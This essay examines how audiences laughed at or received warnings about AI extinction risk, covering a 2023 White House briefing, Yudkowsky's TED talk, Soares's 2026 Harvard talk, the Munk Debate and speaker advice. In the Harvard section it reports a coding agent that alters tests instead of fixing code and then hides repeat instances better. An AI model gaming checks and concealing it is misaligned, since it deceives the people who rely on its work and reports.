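On 30 March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an open letter on the dangers of AI. He then quoted an unnamed expert as saying that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the expert as Yudkowsky and quotes his original article, in which he wrote that everyone would most likely die if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions. Doocy's shorter version left out that condition.

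The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) for that day marks laughter in the room four times during this exchange:

| Line | Speaker | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| AI could pose "profound risks to society and humanity" | Doocy | None |
| "Would you agree that does not sound good?" | Doocy | Laughter |
| "It sounds crazy. But is it?" | Doocy | None |
| Is the president worried that AI could become self-aware? | Doocy | None |
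| Doocy had described the risks "in a very dramatic way" | Jean-Pierre | Laughter |
| Is anything more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying? | Doocy | Laughter |
| "Pretty dramatic" | Jean-Pierre | Laughter |

Every laugh follows an understatement or a remark about how dramatic Doocy was being. The lines that got no laugh were said to the same reporters, in the same room and on the same subject, so this comparison is better than one between two different days. It suggests that the jokes mattered more than the topic, although "profound risks" is also much milder than "everyone on Earth will die".

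Accounts differ on what prompted the first laugh. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* has people laughing straight after Yudkowsky's words, before Doocy made his joke, and again after it. If that is right, the first laugh was a response to the warning itself, or at least to the way Doocy read it out. Asher (2023) describes Jean-Pierre and several others chuckling after the "does not sound good" line, which fits the official transcript. Mediaite also gives the wrong day for the briefing and leaves out the last three laughs. But if people started laughing at the quotation and carried on through the joke, the official transcriber might well have put one mark at the end, so checking the video is the only good way to settle the question.

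The next reporter apologised for moving to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. That remark is stronger evidence than the laughter was that somebody in the room didn't take the warning very seriously. But people say such things after any joking, and a room of journalists was bound to find a colleague's arrest more pressing.

The subject came up again two months later, on 31 May, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. A reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning of human extinction seriously. Kirby spoke of "promise" and "peril" and ended by saying that the administration was taking it "extremely seriously". The White House transcript for that day, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks no laughter during this exchange,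 though it does mark laughter elsewhere, after Kirby's joke about the Pentagon's less enthusiastic reporters and after a quip about the debt limit.

The laughter may have faded because the new statement's eminent signatories made the idea harder to laugh at, but the reporter also asked a plain question with no joke in it, and a different official answered. The official line had hardly changed. In March, moments before the second laugh, Jean-Pierre had told Doocy that the administration was "taking this very seriously".

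People laughed again in July, this time at a joke by President Biden, according to a press pool report in the archive of the American Presidency Project (2023). A reporter had just jokingly asked the leaders of seven technology companies whether they were real when Biden walked in to meet them and said "I'm the AI". The exchange wasn't about extinction, so it doesn't show how the room would have reacted to another warning.

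The story is also wrong about public opinion. In July 2023, less than four months after reporters laughed at Doocy's question, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unless opinion changed enormously that spring, most voters would already have agreed when the reporters laughed.

A speaker's serious tone is a poor guide to how seriously the speaker, or the country, takes AI risk. By 2026 an official could dismiss the risk without joking. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes reporters asking President Trump, as he left Dallas on 10 September, whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that his worry was losing the race to China. Later that month, he abruptly ended a session with the press as a reporter began to challenge his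 description of rogue AI as a "hoax", according to *Trump Handlers Cut Event When He Gets Asked an Extremely Awkward AI Question* (Wilkins, 2026). In a poll by The Argument about three months earlier, 27% of voters had said AI was likely to make humanity extinct.

The questions had also changed. Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026), a transcript from 29 September, opens with a reporter asking who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. People have less reason to laugh at a question about responsibility for a crime than at an understatement about the end of the world, whatever they think of AI.

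### What a fair test would look like

To find out whether laughter at AI risk has faded, researchers would have to keep the speaker, venue, wording and jokes the same and change only the year. They couldn't do this with the White House press corps, who would remember Doocy's joke. They could hire an actor to give the same short talk to new audiences every year, with the same recruitment method and microphone positions. Half the audiences would hear the warning without the "does not sound good" line.

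The talk would also need a joke about something else, in case people had become less inclined to laugh in general. Suppose 8 of 20 audiences laughed at the plain warning in the first year and 3 of 20 did five years later, while the number laughing at a joke about airline food fell from 16 to 11. Both would have dropped by five, so the change would probably have little to do with AI. Each year would need many audiences, because one person's early chuckle can set off a whole room. The researchers should also ask people afterwards how likely they think extinction is, because a quieter room might only mean that everyone had heard the joke before.

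## Did speakers change their talks because of audience reactions?

None of these speakers seems to have said publicly that laughter, applause or a vote at a recorded event made them change a talk. Soares comes closest, but he credits unrecorded private meetings with politicians.

A speaker's own statement would be the best evidence, because only the speaker knows why they dropped a joke. Without one, viewers can compare recordings of the same person over several years. These can show that a talk changed but not why, since the venue, the time allowed and AI itself usually changed too. Advice to speakers is the weakest evidence. After the 2023 TED talk and the Munk Debate, people wrote at length about what the speakers should do differently, but this advice only shows what its writers wanted unless a speaker followed it.

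Harris opened his 2016 talk by predicting that most of his audience would find the danger from AI "kind of cool". He said this more than a minute before their first laugh, so it can't have been a response to the people in that hall. He based the prediction on his own reaction, saying that people who were anything like him would find the subject fun. He may also have seen earlier listeners enjoy it, but he didn't mention any.

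### Private meetings in Washington

Three months before his book with Yudkowsky came out, Soares published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay for his institute, MIRI. He writes that he noticed "the message was really working", for example in private meetings with elected officials, and told Yudkowsky that the time was ripe for a book. By his account, then, reactions in private meetings helped prompt the book, but he doesn't say that he changed the wording, length or jokes of any talk.

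Soares described similar meetings in Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris's podcast interview with both authors. He would arrive with a large stock of arguments and start with the simple case, that people are trying to build machines smarter than themselves and that by default this will go badly. The policymakers would tell him that it made sense, and nobody would ask for his book's worth of rebuttals. People in Silicon Valley had pushed back much more, and he thought their salaries gave them a reason to. A speaker who kept having this experience with policymakers might well drop the rebuttals and give a shorter talk. Soares's 13-minute talk at Harvard would fit that, but he doesn't make the connection.

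Politicians also have practice at agreeing with visitors. Soares acknowledges in the MIRI essay that none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately was yet willing to endorse it publicly.

His other evidence is praise for the manuscript. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. The praise can't have made the book blunter, because it was already written, but it may have encouraged both men to be just as blunt when they promoted it.

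Soares and Yudkowsky might have been blunt whatever anyone thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a disagreement between MIRI and people who prefer a moderate, incremental approach to AI risk. Both sides sincerely believe what they say and don't want to adjust it for publicity, though each thinks its own message is also the better publicity. Speakers in that position will welcome a good reaction but don't need one. On the podcast, Soares and Yudkowsky also said they went public because research on making AI do what its creators intend was falling too far behind the growth in AI's abilities.

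Yudkowsky had heard encouraging reports too. In late March 2023, the day after he published an article calling for a moratorium on AI training, he told an interviewer that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt one, but that his friends kept telling him people outside the technology industry saw things differently. About three weeks later, he told the TED audience he had heard that outsiders were getting the point faster. He based that line on second-hand reports of other people's reactions, which he had heard before the talk.

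### Harris and Yudkowsky in later recordings

Harris repeated much of his TED argument in The Diary Of A CEO's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, a podcast interview recorded after the release of GPT-4. He said progress in AI might be stopped by a world war, a pandemic far worse than COVID or an asteroid impact. In the 2016 TED talk, his list had ended with Justin Bieber as president, which got a laugh. He also retold Stuart Russell's analogy about the aliens, although TED's transcript marks no laughter at that point in the talk.

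On the podcast, Harris dropped the Bieber joke, which had worked in 2016, and kept the one that had met silence. This is only weak evidence that he ignored the 2016 reactions, because a podcast has no live audience to laugh and the Bieber joke had aged.

Harris also used dogs instead of the ants from his TED talk. He asked listeners to imagine that dogs had invented humans to look after them. The arrangement has gone well for most dogs, he said, but people would kill them all if a lethal virus started jumping from dogs to humans, and the dogs would never know why. Unlike the ant analogy, this addresses the objection that machines will stay friendly because people built them. Harris mentioned that he had talked to a few people who believe greater intelligence brings better ethics, so conversations with individuals may explain the change better than audience reactions do.

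He also drew new material from events. He had expected companies to keep a powerful AI disconnected from the internet while they decided whether it was safe, and was surprised that they had put their systems online without waiting.

Yudkowsky's later recordings are less useful for this comparison. He debated three futurists online in January 2026, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). His podcast with Harris had no audience in the room either, so he had no crowd laughter to wait for or talk over in either recording.

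Even if the laughter in Vancouver bothered him, he kept using dry humour. At TED he had said that he didn't expect robot armies with glowing red eyes, which would at least make a fun movie. On Making Sense he said that AI companies had matched Hollywood clichés he had once found ridiculous, such as the computer that Captain Kirk defeats with confusing sentences.

### Soares at Harvard

*Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, gives the fullest account of a recent event as a performance. It covers the Harvard talk of March 2026 and allows a rough comparison with Yudkowsky's talk.

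| | Yudkowsky at TED, 2023 | Soares at Harvard, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared talk | Just under 6 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| Conversation and questions | About 5 minutes | About 48 minutes |
| Slides | None | News stories about AI winning mathematics medals |
| Opening | A joke about his late invitation | A story about intelligent crabs |
| What people could keep | Not discussed | Self-driving cars, medical AI and chatbots |
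| Note of hope | Humanity might wake up and decide to live | The book's title starts with "If" |

Soares asked people to imagine that mad scientists were breeding very intelligent "razor crabs" and planned to put them in control of Facebook accounts, factories and weapons. "Maybe you would laugh it off," he said. But he argued that people should worry once the crabs made progress, and certainly before they started winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then pointed to news stories about language models that had won such medals.

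This opening handles laughter more deliberately than Yudkowsky's talk did. Someone who finds the crabs funny has an obvious moment to laugh before the medals turn the joke into a warning, whereas Yudkowsky left little time after his dry remarks. The Tech reports that Soares spoke "frankly and sharply" but doesn't mention laughter or pauses. Kestin and Soares give the address of a public recording, so anyone can time the pauses.

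Soares also used examples closer to everyday life. He described a coding agent that changes the tests instead of fixing the code, apologises when someone objects, and sometimes does it again but hides it better. He mentioned a case in which ChatGPT allegedly drove a teenager to suicide, and tools such as OpenClaw that let language models act online with little supervision. These examples look like the more realistic, near-term scenarios that some of Yudkowsky's viewers had asked for in 2023.

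Audience reactions probably don't explain why Soares's talk differed from Yudkowsky's. They are different speakers, Soares had more than twice as much time, and AI systems hadn't won any Olympiad gold medals when Yudkowsky spoke. Soares also kept the outlandish scenarios. In one, an AI meant to keep a social network's users happy creates fake users, who are easier to please, and then "eats the Sun" for the energy to make more.

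The Harvard format is no better as evidence of a lesson learned. The prepared talk took up about a fifth of the event, compared with just over half of TED's video, so the audience had far more chance to raise objections, but Soares's other events were similar. The day before Soares visited the University of Texas at Austin in February 2026, his host, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, promised a brief talk and an "extremely lively Q&A" (Aaronson 2026). Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), held the day after the main Harvard event, was listed as an hour at lunchtime. Mox's *Q&A with Nate Soares* drew 46 people.

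But authors often promote books this way. Melanie Mitchell, one of the Munk sceptics, did much the same at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, they say they gave brief talks based on their books and spent most of the event in discussion. Yudkowsky had six minutes because TED set that limit.

### Advice after the TED talk

LessWrong users gave Yudkowsky plenty of advice in 2023, much of it contradictory. One viewer, who said they worked in the field because of him, thought he was a poor public speaker and should improve quickly or step aside. The viewer feared he was polarising people, because opponents brought up his statements more angrily than those of Tegmark or the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Another user suspected this comparison was unfair. Yudkowsky was also the loudest voice, as the first viewer admitted, so people would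 quote him more often whatever his manner.

The standing ovation did change some of the advice. The user who credited it to Yudkowsky's raw, blunt delivery warned that a more skilful speaker might seem to have an ulterior motive. Someone, apparently the viewer who had wanted him to step aside, replied that this was an excellent point and agreed that an unpolished speaker might be fine. There is no sign that the ovation changed Yudkowsky's own ideas about public speaking.

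Other users wanted Yudkowsky to change his vocabulary. One thought that "paperclip maximizer", a nickname for an AI that pursues a worthless goal without limit, makes the danger sound like a joke, and that talk of tiny machines sounds too much like science fiction. This user suggested mentioning sabotage of nuclear facilities, a collapse in financial markets or an engineered virus instead. The advice fits his answers to Anderson, where he brought up "tiny molecular squiggles" and blood cells with sapphire vessels, better than the talk itself, where he never mentioned paperclips. But Anderson had asked him to describe how an AI might do harm, and he had warned that the more detail he gave, the harder it would be to follow.

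Specific scenarios also have a drawback. A viewer who wanted more of them conceded that the audience might have got stuck on whether a particular one could happen. People had the same argument on the Effective Altruism Forum after the Munk Debate. One person asked for step-by-step accounts of how AI could kill everyone, and another worried that people would just look for flaws in them. A third replied that nobody is convinced by the alternative, which is to insist that the AI will find a way because it's so smart.

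Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have said that he took any of this advice. Even if he now uses more familiar examples, he might be doing so because AI has supplied them.

### Advice after the Munk Debate

In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt advises people who want to warn the public about AI to explain why the argument that past fears of technology came to nothing doesn't apply, rather than rely on logic alone. He would also start with a framework, including the point that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, and return to it whenever an opponent says that smart machines will be kind.

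One of his readers gave a shorter answer to Mitchell's complaint about science fiction: "You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?" The reply might have got a laugh, and it shows how people can dismiss a real danger because it sounds like fiction.

Both sides can use history, however. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, a commenter noted that Tegmark had prepared the audience for his argument about AI with a rule of thumb based on weapons growing from sticks to guns to bombs. Another person replied that Tegmark hadn't claimed AI must be dangerous because weapons had become more powerful. Either way, if one side uses history to frighten an audience, the audience may reasonably ask why the other side can't use it to reassure them.

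Von Wendt also recommended pairing speakers with different views, such as Bengio and Yudkowsky, because he suspected that the contrast between Mitchell and LeCun had helped them. He called the idea highly speculative. *Munk Debate on AI*, another LessWrong post, also noted that the two sceptics disagreed, but argued that the debate would have been more interesting if LeCun's partner had been someone else who thinks advanced AI will be easy to make safe. The two recommendations differ partly because von Wendt was thinking about how to win.

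Redesigning a debating strategy around such an unreliable vote would have been a mistake. Von Wendt recognised that the change in the vote might be random, but for the sake of the exercise he assumed that his side had been unconvincing.

Bengio replied to the post but said nothing about arguing differently next time. His comment only corrected the figure for superhuman AI and mentioned that he had started writing about AI safety recently, though he had read papers on it for about a decade. His silence on the advice is mildly informative because he had read the post. LeCun and Mitchell don't seem to have commented publicly on how the Toronto audience reacted.

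Before the debate, Griffiths interviewed all four speakers about how they intended to argue, and Munk Debates released the interviews as a podcast. For a better comparison, someone could check each plan against the debate and then against a later appearance. If a speaker planned an argument, used it in Toronto and then dropped it, they may well have done so because of the audience's reaction, though it might equally have been because of an opponent's.

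### Should a talk about extinction be funny?

Humour holds people's attention, and TED's popular talks have about three times as many laughs as its unpopular ones, though good speakers may simply be funnier. In his public speaking guide *TED talks*, Anderson (2016) praises a talk by the scientist Sophie Scott, who had the whole audience howling with laughter within two minutes by playing a recording of people laughing. He thought none of them would think of laughter in quite the same way again. But Scott's talk was about laughter, so the audience's reaction was an example of her subject.

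A joke about AI needs some other link to the argument. Harris's chicken joke has one, because he goes on to argue that the scale of intelligence extends far above human beings. The crab joke works in a similar way. People who remember either joke will also remember a step in the reasoning, which is less true of the Burning Man joke.

Harris's own complaint that people enjoy the danger too much is the best argument against using humor in these talks, since a funny talk is more enjoyable than a grim one. In the MIRI essay, Soares also argues that listeners are good at picking up social cues, so they take the danger more seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious, serious threat. A joke might suggest that the speaker doesn't mean it. The viewer who found the applause for Yudkowsky disturbing asked how to keep these occasions more serious.

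Soares's advice doesn't rule out jokes, however. He explains in a note that he objects to cowardice in what people say, not in their tone, and he still told the Harvard audience that everyone could die when he talked about the crabs. A reader who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* on LessWrong agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when it isn't obvious to the audience. The line about laughing off the crabs avoids that mistake, since it allows that a sensible person might laugh at first.

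Some people who take AI risk seriously also laugh about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once asked a colleague late at night how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered, "whirling knives." An Effective Altruism Forum user shared Carlsmith's passage about the exchange and called it "hilarious."

A joke is probably riskier for a speaker whom the audience already doubts. A joke that does little harm to a Turing Award winner's credibility can make an unknown speaker look like a crank. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, an older LessWrong post, argues that speakers with little credibility will almost entirely fail to get people thinking about existential risk.

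Applause can also mislead a speaker. In his early essay *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky considered the sentence "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI". Hardly anyone would say the opposite, so listeners probably learn nothing new from it unless details follow. He was tempted to give a talk made up only of such lines and see how long the audience took to start laughing. A speaker who kept every line that got applause and cut every line that got an awkward laugh could unintentionally produce a talk like that.
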